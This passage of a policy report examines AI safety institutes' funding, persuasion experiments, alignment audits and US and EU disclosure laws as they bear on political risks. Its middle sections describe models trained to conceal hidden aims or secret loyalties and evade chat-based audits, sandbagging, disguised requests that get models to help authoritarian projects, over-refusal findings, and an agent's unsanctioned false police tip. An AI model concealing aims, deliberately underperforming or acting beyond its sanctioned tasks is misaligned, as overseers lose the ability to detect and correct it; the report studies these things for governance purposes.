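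The same bargain would be much worse for research on political risks. Suppose AISI depended on a developer's credits and wanted to find out whether the developer's model secretly favoured the company's chief executive. The company could let the credits lapse, supply a version of the model specially prepared for the investigation, or ask for the right to read the findings before publication. A joint laboratory therefore needs a contract that fixes the contribution for several years, lets the scientists choose the questions and gives no funder a veto over publication.

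### How public budgets compare with company budgets

AISI's extra £120 million is worth about $161 million at the exchange rate Reuters used. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The British increase equals 0.9% of that amount, or about 21 hours of Anthropic's revenue that quarter.

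That percentage compares a grant that may last for years with three months of sales. If AISI spreads the money over three years, it comes to about $54 million a year, while Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate is $68 billion a year, so the ratio falls to 0.08%. Revenue is also a poor measure of research effort, because most of it may go to the computing that serves customers. A better comparison would use whatever Anthropic spends on safety research itself, which this one leaves out.

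Testing a model costs far less than building one, so a government's safety budget should be compared with the cost of the work rather than with developers' spending. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposed an enlarged CAISSI with a yearly budget of $67 million to $155 million, after a set-up cost of $155 million to $275 million. AISI's planned £60 million, about $80 million, falls within that yearly range, while CAISSI's $15 million is less than a quarter of the minimum. By this measure, Britain's funding is close to adequate and that of the United States is not. However, FAS had catastrophic risks in mind, and a body that also studied persuasion, secret loyalties and the misuse of models by officials would probably cost more.

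The gap in wealth matters most when governments and companies want to buy the same things, above all skilled people and computing power.

### Pay, hiring and dependence on companies

AISI pays less than private employers, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider it very good at bringing top technical people into government. CAISSI has well-known people too, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work. Some researchers evidently accept a lower salary for work they think is important, though it is harder to know how many will stay.

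Money limits how many researchers an institute can employ. If each researcher cost $300,000 a year including overheads, CAISSI's regular $10 million would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computing. A bill to establish CAISSI in law would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed lifting the cap but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew the right number.

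Instability also makes it harder for an institute to recruit. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor resigned within months. The people best able to test frontier models have usually learned how at a company that builds them, so a government that distrusts one company's former employees loses many of the best candidates. If it hires freely from these companies, however, its testers may have friends, shares or future jobs at the companies they test. Ordinary rules on financial interests and waiting periods can reduce these conflicts of interest, but strict rules make hiring harder.

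The difference in resources may already show in the results. In safety documents for three of their 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISSI with none, according to Transformer. Money is probably part of the reason, but AISI also has better connections in its own government, where its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. CAISSI may also have found problems that nobody made public.

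Computing is expensive because it has to be secure. FAS wanted its enlarged institute to have dedicated high-security facilities, which help explain why setting it up would cost more than running it for a year. An institute can send questions to a model over the internet fairly cheaply, but to search the model's internals for a secret loyalty, its staff need either a copy of the model or deep access to the company's systems. Thieves and foreign intelligence services would want to steal a copy, so companies have a reasonable excuse for refusing to give one to an office that can't protect it.

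### A third of AI research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024, AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. Strauss and colleagues later found much higher shares, but they counted only generative AI papers from eleven leading organisations.

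The argument is that making AI more capable will not automatically solve certain technical problems. Researchers don't know how to oversee systems that outperform them, how to stop models from deceiving people, or how to read a model's internal workings reliably. Solutions take time, so the work has to start before the dangerous systems exist. This supports a large increase in spending, but it doesn't show that the share should be a third rather than a quarter or a half, so the figure is best read as a judgement about priorities.

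The rule would direct about £133 million a year of UKRI's £1.6 billion to safety research, more than twice AISI's planned annual budget. It would produce far more if applied to companies. Reuters put Anthropic's operating expenses at over $12 billion last year. If even half of that went to research, a third of the research spending would be $2 billion, or 25 times AISI's planned annual budget. Most of the new money would therefore stay inside the companies, which would still choose the research questions and decide what to publish.

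That is a serious weakness for political risks. A company could meet its one-third target just by making its models more obedient, which also improves the product. Chief executives are unlikely to commission studies of how they themselves might seize power. Governments could collect part of the money as a levy and give it to an independent funder. They would also need auditors to check what companies had labelled as safety research, because many projects serve both safety and product development.

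### Bengio's network of laboratories

In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio called for a network of independent non-profit laboratories to carry out the research. They would work together to defend democracy and human rights and to protect people from rogue AI, and international and democratic institutions would oversee them. He wanted several laboratories so that no single failure could ruin the project and no one could gain too much economic, political or military power through it.

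The design addresses a problem that neither AISI nor CAISSI can solve from inside a government. Suppose a president pressed a national laboratory to bury its finding that the army's new AI system would obey illegal orders. If laboratories in other countries had tested the same system, they could still report the result. If the president instead took over the laboratory and its AI, the others would have systems of similar strength. For both protections, the laboratories need their own copies of the important models and funding that the president can't cut off. Money committed years ahead by several governments would be safer than an annual grant from the host country.

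Cost is the main difficulty. To build defensive AI of the kind Bengio wanted, the laboratories would have to keep up with companies that spend billions of dollars a year. They could save money by building on company models, but that would make them dependent on the companies again. More laboratories also mean more places from which someone could steal a dangerous system. The public would have to trust the overseers to notice if a laboratory went wrong, because much of the work would be secret.

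A more modest network could test models and develop ways to detect secret loyalties without building frontier systems itself. Five laboratories with AISI's present budget would cost about $400 million a year, which a group of rich democracies could easily afford. They would still need developers to give them access. AISI went 17 days without it, which suggests that a network relying on goodwill could lose access whenever a powerful government objected.

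## What safety research has found about political risks

AISI has directly studied one political risk, the use of chatbots to change people's political opinions. Research on concentrated power is newer and tests models rather than people. Some researchers train models to have hidden aims and see whether auditors can find those aims, and others count how often models refuse to help someone take power.

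### Chatbots and political opinions

One of the largest studies of AI persuasion comes from AISI and four universities. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reported three experiments with 76,977 British adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each conversation, one of 19 language models tried to persuade the participant of a position on one of 707 political issues, such as a policy on immigration or taxation. The researchers balanced left-wing positions against right-wing ones.

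Before and after the conversation, participants rated how far they agreed with statements of that position, on a scale from 0 to 100. A control group gave ratings without having a persuasive conversation. The effect is how much higher the average rating afterwards was among people who talked to a model than in the control group. It averaged 9.4 points across all the conditions.

The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

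They also varied the models and their instructions to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. Post-training, in the table below, is the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 version against August 2024 version) | 3.50 |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
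| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |

Tailoring arguments to each participant added less than half a point here, although people often fear that AI will win votes this way, as in the campaign that Sahoo and Chhawacharia imagine. The models had only a participant's initial opinion, the reasons for it and, in some versions, nine personal details such as age and party, so a campaign with years of browsing records might do better. Even so, a law that only restricted the use of voters' data would probably leave the models with most of their persuasive power.

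Giving information made the AI more persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to argue with facts, and fewer than ten under other instructions.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. The researchers used another AI model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after checking that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the share of accurate claims from the newer GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when the instructions emphasised facts. In the combination of model and instructions expected to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

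When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. A model producing two dozen claims in nine minutes probably makes false ones because it runs out of true ones. If so, a fact-checking rule for political chatbots would give voters more accurate information without making the chatbots much less persuasive.

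Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that people with little computing power could build persuasive systems. They raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. Rules that cover only frontier models would not apply to such a system. However, a modified version of GPT-4o chose the small model's replies, and the researchers had trained that version on more than 56,000 conversations with paid participants. Someone with only a laptop would struggle to copy this method, though a well-funded party could.

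Some developers limit what their models will argue for. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request in the same test, without any trick to get round its safeguards. These limits do little to protect elections, because a model that refuses to recruit terrorists can still argue about ordinary political issues such as income tax.

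### From a paid survey to an election

The 9.4-point effect comes from people who had agreed to take part, were paid, and had to exchange at least two messages with the model. Most voters have no such reason to engage in a dense political argument with an AI model. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this the most important limit on their findings. They cite early evidence that the long, information-heavy conversations that persuade best may also be the hardest to bring about outside a survey.

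Participants also heard only one side, whereas voters in a campaign hear several, and the other party can use chatbots too. Participants rated policies rather than voting, and someone whose rating of a housing policy rises from 40 to 50 may still vote as their family always has.

By a rough calculation, the effect on an electorate depends heavily on how many voters a campaign reaches. If 5% of voters have one conversation a month before polling day, each conversation has the average effect of 9.4 points, and 40% of that effect lasts, average agreement across the electorate rises by about 0.2 points (0.05 × 9.4 × 0.4). If half of all voters had the conversation, the rise would be about 1.9 points, which could matter in a close race if votes followed opinions.

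Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but hardly any campaign could get half the electorate to talk to its chatbot. The maker of a popular general-purpose chatbot might already reach that many voters. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), hundreds of millions of people talk to such chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The greater danger to elections may therefore be a company that quietly slants the answers of a product people already use. The AISI experiments did not test this. A slight slant would presumably persuade people less per conversation than open advocacy, but it could influence them for years.

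In one experiment, the same 2026 study compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts. That fits the earlier finding about information, since no debater can produce relevant facts as quickly as a language model. It also weakens the reassuring idea that a campaign could get the same result by hiring good canvassers. But the participants were again in a text conversation set up by researchers, so the result is weak evidence of how many voters would choose to have one.

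### Searching a model for hidden aims

In an alignment audit, auditors search a model for hidden aims. An ordinary safety test usually starts with a known danger, such as help with a cyberattack, but alignment auditors may not know what they are looking for or whether there is anything to find.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one group trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four other teams, who knew nothing about this training, then investigated the model. Three could inspect its internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it.

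*AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. The team that did not could only converse with the model. Access mattered because conversation depends on the model's cooperation, and this model had been trained to keep quiet. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Auditors could recover hidden aims with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Auditors can also search the training data for whatever taught the model its aim, without relying on the model's answers.

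Four teams and one model are thin evidence for a general rule. Only one team had restricted access, so its failure might partly reflect its members' skill or luck. But in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), conversation was also not enough for auditors to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger found that audits limited to conversation missed narrowly targeted secret loyalties.

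Marks and colleagues' results are encouraging for anyone worried about a chief executive who builds a hidden loyalty into a company's models, but their experiment tested a different hidden aim. A model that chases high grades does so in many ordinary conversations, which gives auditors plenty of evidence, whereas a loyalty might affect a model's behaviour only on the day of a coup. *AuditBench* partly addresses this by offering a set of models with a wide range of hidden behaviours, some more resistant to questioning than others, so that researchers can compare auditing tools on the same targets.

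Governments therefore can't rule out a secret loyalty by auditing a model through a chat window. Even a regulator with deeper access needs to know that the company has handed over the real training data and the model's real internals. Otherwise the head of the company could pass an audit by choosing what the auditors see.

### AI that puts the law first

An honest model with no hidden aims could still obey a president who orders it to break the law. In the Fordham Law Review, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) proposed "law-following AI" as an answer. Under this proposal, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises it, developers should design advanced AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for.

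The argument draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. A company driver whose boss tells him to ignore red lights still has to stop at them, and he is legally responsible if he doesn't. Because agents keep their own duty to obey the law, an employer can't easily profit by delegating harmful acts to staff. AI agents without that duty would remove this protection, since an employer could have them break the law on as large a scale as it could afford.

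Under this approach, robots would follow the law when it conflicts with the head of state's orders. The officials in Forethought's military scenario left that conflict unresolved when they bought robots to follow both. If a government ordered robots built this way to close parliament, they would refuse, much as soldiers today might.

Some abuses of power are legal, however, as auditing every donor to an opposition party might be. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes the general problem. Legislators mostly wrote existing laws without considering that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when AI takes them at superhuman speed or scale. Many laws also depend on a person's intent, a concept that does not apply straightforwardly to a machine.

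If a junta controls the courts and the legislature, an AI system that refuses to break the law helps the junta. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found in *Blind Refusal* that models trained for safety routinely refuse to help people get round rules, even rules that are deeply unjust or imposed by an illegitimate authority. They call such refusals a failure of moral reasoning.

Requests for political criticism show a similar pattern. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested requests for critical flyers and poems about different governments. Models refused an average of 14% of requests about governments that were permissive about speech and 34% of requests about restrictive ones. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, classified the governments using ratings from the NGO Freedom House. Developers may not have intended this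 difference. A model might have learned to be careful about countries where criticism is dangerous or illegal, but dissidents still get less help where they need it most.

These results suggest that "obey the law" is too simple an instruction, though they don't refute the case for law-following AI. A better instruction might tell a model to refuse orders that would cancel elections, ignore courts or use force against lawful opposition, even if someone later changes the law to permit them. Whoever writes that list gains a say over what future governments may do, so voters may reasonably want to know who writes it.

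### Do models refuse to help people take power?

Researchers have started to measure how models respond when people ask for help gaining power. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 576 such requests to 24 models, half American and half Chinese. In some requests the user would gain power at nobody's expense, in others somebody else would lose power, and in the rest the user would take it from somebody else. They also sent 192 requests unrelated to power that a cautious model might decline, such as requests for dark fiction.

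On average, the 24 models refused 3% of requests to gain power without reducing anyone else's, 15% of requests to make someone else lose power and 24% of requests to take power from someone. The order was the same for every model. They also refused more often when more people would lose power, rejecting 14% of requests to take it from an individual and 41% of requests to take it from a whole society.

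In more than half of the cases, the models helped someone who wanted to take power from a society. This is less alarming than it sounds, because none of the requests specified any means, and the researchers deliberately left out explicitly illegal ones. An opposition party trying to win an election also wants to take power from someone. A model that refused every such request would be useless in democratic politics, so the right refusal rate is well below 100%, but nobody has worked out what it is.

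The differences between models are easier to interpret. The most cautious model refused about 35% of requests and the least cautious about 1%, so anyone who got a refusal could try another model. Models that refused many requests about power also tended to refuse many unrelated requests, which suggests that much of the difference comes from general caution rather than from distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate power.

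The requests in Martorell and colleagues' study described the user as a newcomer, as established or as already dominant. Within each of the three types of request, this made no detectable difference to how often models refused. When the researchers pooled the three types, more powerful users got somewhat more refusals, but the statistical evidence was weak. Models therefore seem to treat dominant users almost the same as newcomers. This should worry people who are concerned about presidents and chief executives, because most accounts of AI-enabled coups see the central danger as a dominant person who wants still more power.

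When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that the models would refuse a request about power roughly doubled. This could help restrain a leader whose AI workforce had to ask outside models for help. But as Martorell and colleagues note, it also gives agents a reason to pose as humans.

Their test probably overstates how often people are refused in practice. It recorded only the first answer, although a user can rephrase and try again. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and switching it back on reduced refusals on average in a preliminary check of eight models.

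Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* comes closer to testing for an illegitimate seizure of power, because it asks models to help with openly authoritarian projects. Some frontier models refused when Hall asked directly, but all of them complied when he disguised the request. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) adapts his test into 96 requests, twelve on each of eight subjects, including military coups, election manipulation, surveillance and the suppression of opponents. Scoring each subject separately is useful because a model might refuse to help plan a coup but still help design a system for watching journalists.

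Refusals therefore stop people who ask openly and give up easily. A general with competent staff would get past them, but having to disguise every request may slow the conspirators down and give others more chances to notice.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

In a letter dated 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, told the British government that the methods behind all this work may prove inadequate. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the government published the next day, warned that AI could become more capable faster than people learn to oversee and control it. The directors added that they remained "highly uncertain" about this.

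Their warning rests on AI companies' increasing use of AI to develop their next models. According to the letter, as quoted in The Straits Times, self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". If this makes models improve faster, developers will have less time to fix the "significant limitations" of current safety techniques described in the letter.

Some measurements support AISI's concern. It tracks the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete alone, and *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that this length was once doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, which raised annual growth from nearly threefold to more than fivefold, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. AISI has no comparable measure for safety methods,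 which are much harder to measure with one number. The claim that they are falling behind is therefore an expert judgement, though it comes from people who test models before their public release.

The AI Security Institute had already said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that progress had outpaced several practices for overseeing frontier systems, and that risks now appear during development rather than only after release. It proposed working out better practices with developers and said it did not want to impose requirements on them.

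De Zoete and Burnikell's letter mainly warned about people losing control of AI, rather than a person using AI to take control of a country. But Forethought's account of secret loyalties assumes that AI will do most of the research at AI companies, and the letter is evidence that this assumption is becoming more realistic. The letter also undercuts any plan that relies on refusals or on law-following AI, because nobody can promise that a future military system will refuse an illegal order unless today's methods can be shown to work on much stronger models.

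Burnham responded by proposing four principles for an international agreement. The first, according to the Prime Minister's Office, is that AI "does what we want" and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Whether this reduces political risk depends on who "we" are. On a literal reading, a model that did exactly what a prime minister wanted would satisfy the principle, even if he wanted to ignore an election result. Burnham's principle that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks would do more to prevent such abuse, provided the experts don't answer to the prime minister.

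### Which risks research can reduce

Secret loyalties are the political risk that safety research is most likely to reduce. Auditors have found a hidden aim in a model when they could examine its internals and training data, and better tools should let them find subtler ones. Even an imperfect audit might deter a chief executive from giving a model a secret loyalty, since he or she would have a great deal to lose if auditors found it.

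Research can also help reduce the risk of an AI workforce loyal to one leader. If developers learn to build models that reliably refuse plainly illegal orders, AI soldiers and officials could provide part of the check that human ones provide now. But researchers can't make a defence ministry buy those models or stop it from retraining them. That requires a law on who may command AI and what it must refuse.

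Research on AI persuasion mostly measures the danger. Developers can make popular chatbots more accurate, and Hackenburg and colleagues found a form of training that did so without making the models any more persuasive. But anyone with money and an open-weight model can train it differently. The measurements still give election authorities reason to worry less about tailored messages and more about long conversations full of unchecked claims.

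Safety research offers less against surveillance and repression. A system that reads every message an opposition party sends may be accurate and legal and do what its operators tell it, and so pass most of the tests described here. Safety research also offers less against risks in relations between states. AISI can measure how fast AI's hacking ability is growing, which helps ministries prepare their defences, but measuring this doesn't slow any country down.

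Safety research helps least with exclusive access, where one company's private models are far ahead of everyone else's. In that case, better alignment only makes the models more useful to the people who control them. Evaluations could at least show how large the lead is, but only if the company tells someone that the models exist.

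## What companies must disclose to governments

Three US states have passed laws that make companies tell governments about models that the public can't use. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day as New York's, but its duties on safety frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws put their heaviest duties on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models above a compute threshold.

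The EU's AI Act sets general duties for developers, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes in detail how to meet them. The code is voluntary. A developer may show that it complies with the Act in some other way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

Under these laws, governments learn about AI from published safety frameworks, reports on models, incident reports and employees who speak up. The risks a law covers largely determine what companies must disclose.

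### Which political risks the laws cover

Most of the duties in the three state laws depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

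If a president ordered AI soldiers to close the legislature and nobody got hurt, this would not be a catastrophic risk under any of the three laws, because there would be no casualties and little damage. Even if the soldiers killed hundreds of people, they would probably fall outside the definition as long as the president supervised them closely, since they would have human oversight and be under their user's control. The definition is suited to accidents, terrorists and runaway software, but not to an AI workforce that follows orders.

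The California, New York and Illinois laws all exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a defence contract with strict secrecy terms might override a developer's duty to report to the state. The New York and Illinois laws cover only developers that are individuals, companies or other nongovernmental organisations, so a government agency that trained its own frontier model would apparently not have to file any reports.

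The EU code is broader. It lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: offensive hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other risks that could be systemic, and the code's stated aims include protecting democracy and the rule of law. Concentrated power could therefore count as a systemic risk, but each company decides whether its own model creates that risk.

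| Political risk | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Not covered | Not on the list of four, though a company may identify it |
| Manipulation of voters | Not covered | Covered as harmful manipulation |
| Surveillance and repression | Not covered | Not on the list of four, but violations of fundamental rights can be reportable incidents |
| Instability between states | Only through weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and loss of control | Only through weapons, hacking and loss of control |

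Even the entry for manipulation is open to interpretation. In AISI's experiments, ordinary chatbots changed people's opinions on issues such as taxation, which a developer could reasonably call debate rather than harmful manipulation.

Among the disclosures in the New York and Illinois laws, the ownership statement comes closest to showing who controls a developer. From 2027, large, privately held developers must name anyone who owns 5% or more of the company. For publicly traded companies, the New York State Senate set the threshold at 50%, so a founder with 40% of the shares would not be named. Ownership is also only a rough guide to control, because some founders hold shares with extra votes.

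### Safety frameworks

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety framework on its website, but no official has to approve it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability limits the company tests for, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models and how it manages risks from its internal use of them. The company must follow the framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

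The company also decides how demanding its framework is. SB 53 requires it to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, but neither law sets a minimum level of safety. A developer can formally comply by promising to "consider appropriate safeguards" if a model becomes dangerous. Because companies can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, they have an incentive to make vague promises like this one, which are almost impossible to break.

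Publishing frameworks is still useful. Researchers can compare companies, and a chief executive who wants to drop a commitment has to do it in public. But outsiders can't tell from a framework whether the company did what it describes.

One of the ten subjects comes close to covering secret loyalties. Developers must describe how they protect unreleased models from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". That could help against a rogue engineer, but it does little against a chief executive who orders the modification, because the company could treat the change as authorised.

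Companies that sign the European Commission's code must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, which could warn officials early that one company is pulling ahead of the others. Finally, they must describe whether and how governments influence their decisions to develop, release or use a model, which would show, if they answer honestly, whether a head of state had a say in them.

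### Reports on models

The state laws require developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The basic report covers details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. In Illinois, these summaries must be machine-readable, which would make it easier to compare companies.

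A company could nominally comply by publishing a two-paragraph report stating that it tested the model and found the risk acceptable. It may also redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the unredacted version for five years. Under the EU code, a company sends a fuller Model Report to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. According to ALLAI's (2025) analysis of the code, this report covers the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and reduced its systemic risks.

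Reports on internal use matter more for the risk of exclusive access, because a small group with a secret lead would have no reason to release its best model. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. In California the developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule, but in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to it. The public never sees these summaries, and within the government only officials with a specific reason may read them.

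The summaries could reveal that a powerful unreleased model exists. But they only have to cover catastrophic risk, so a company doesn't have to disclose how far the model is ahead of its competitors' models, or which executives can use it without supervision. The EU code also covers models in development, but its Model Report is due before release, so a company that kept a model for itself might never have to send one.

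### A serious incident discovered on a Monday

Under the state laws, "critical safety incidents" include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, but not deception in a test designed to provoke it.

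In a hypothetical case, an AI agent escapes its developer's control, permanently wrecks a power station's control equipment and injures two workers. The developer is large, has signed the EU code and operates in all four jurisdictions. It becomes reasonably sure of these facts at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027.

| Rules | What starts the clock | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
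| EU code | Becoming aware of the incident | AI Office | Wednesday 6 January |
| RAISE Act | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | New York's Department of Financial Services | Thursday 7 January, 9 a.m. |
| SB 315 | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | Thursday 7 January, 9 a.m. |
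| SB 53 | Discovering the incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 19 January |

The EU deadline is two days because the incident involves critical infrastructure. It would be five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the longest deadline is 15 days. If the agent still posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three state laws would require the company to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

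These dates assume that the company knew what had happened on Monday morning. Suppose it saw only a worrying pattern in its logs that day and finished its investigation a week later. California did not define "discovering", so the company could argue that its 15 days began on 11 January and ended on the 26th. New York has two triggers, and the company might try to rely on the later one. In Illinois the only trigger is a reasonable belief, which makes delay harder to defend. Its rule is therefore the clearest of the three, though lawyers can still argue about when a belief became reasonable.

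A first report sent within three days will often be wrong or incomplete. The EU code deals with this by requiring companies to send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The state laws allow companies to amend a report but don't require it.

Voters will learn little from incident reports, because all three states exempt them from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The secrecy protects details that hackers could use, but it also means that only a few people in the executive branch may know about an incident that embarrasses the government, unless officials pass the report on.

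Officials may not be able to do much with a report either. The Future Society (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI governance, concluded that the capacity to respond to serious AI incidents "exists on paper only". It also found that giving companies effective incentives to disclose incidents is difficult. A company that watches its models less closely will discover fewer incidents and report fewer. The EU code tries to prevent this by requiring companies to track relevant information before anything goes wrong, because logs may be lost or overwritten by the time a company notices an incident.

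### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police system marked it as spam. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

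None of the three state laws would have required Anthropic to report the tip, even if all of them had been in force. Nobody died, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the model misled the police rather than its developer. A shorter deadline would not have helped much, because every deadline starts from some kind of discovery, and part of the delay came before Anthropic noticed what had happened.

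The harm in this case was trivial, but the same action could have political consequences. An agent might send the police a plausible accusation against an opposition candidate a week before an election, and officers might search her office before the developer found the message in its logs. One such tip could be an accident, but several hundred, all about members of one party, would suggest a coordinated campaign, even though each tip would still be too minor to report.

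*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act by Gomez and colleagues, which found no way to add up related incidents that are too small to count on their own, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. The missing rule on irreversibility may matter most for concentrated power, because a seizure of power might cause few injuries and still be very hard to undo.

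A duty to report every near miss could overwhelm regulators. Schwab and colleagues note that AISI alone recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in ten test runs. A sensible compromise would be for companies to submit a quarterly count of minor incidents by type, with full reports only on those that involve police, courts, elections or the armed forces.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. An engineer who finds a secret loyalty in a model can worry about it even if it doesn't meet the definition of an incident, but she may not be able to tell anyone safely.

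SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who has the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The engineer's discovery might not meet the second condition, because a secret loyalty could threaten the constitution without threatening 50 lives. She might have a better case if the company had lied about following its safety framework, because that would break the law.

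If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must meet the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence" to prove that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share what it receives with their directors and officers every quarter. They don't have to share a complaint with an officer it accuses, but the law doesn't forbid them from doing so. A company could therefore technically comply even if its channel sent complaints about the chief executive directly to the chief executive.

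The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) contained similar protections and added the state's emergency agency to the list of recipients, but left out California's rule on the burden of proof. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees in New York depend on other laws. The EU code leaves the existing EU directive on whistleblowers in place.

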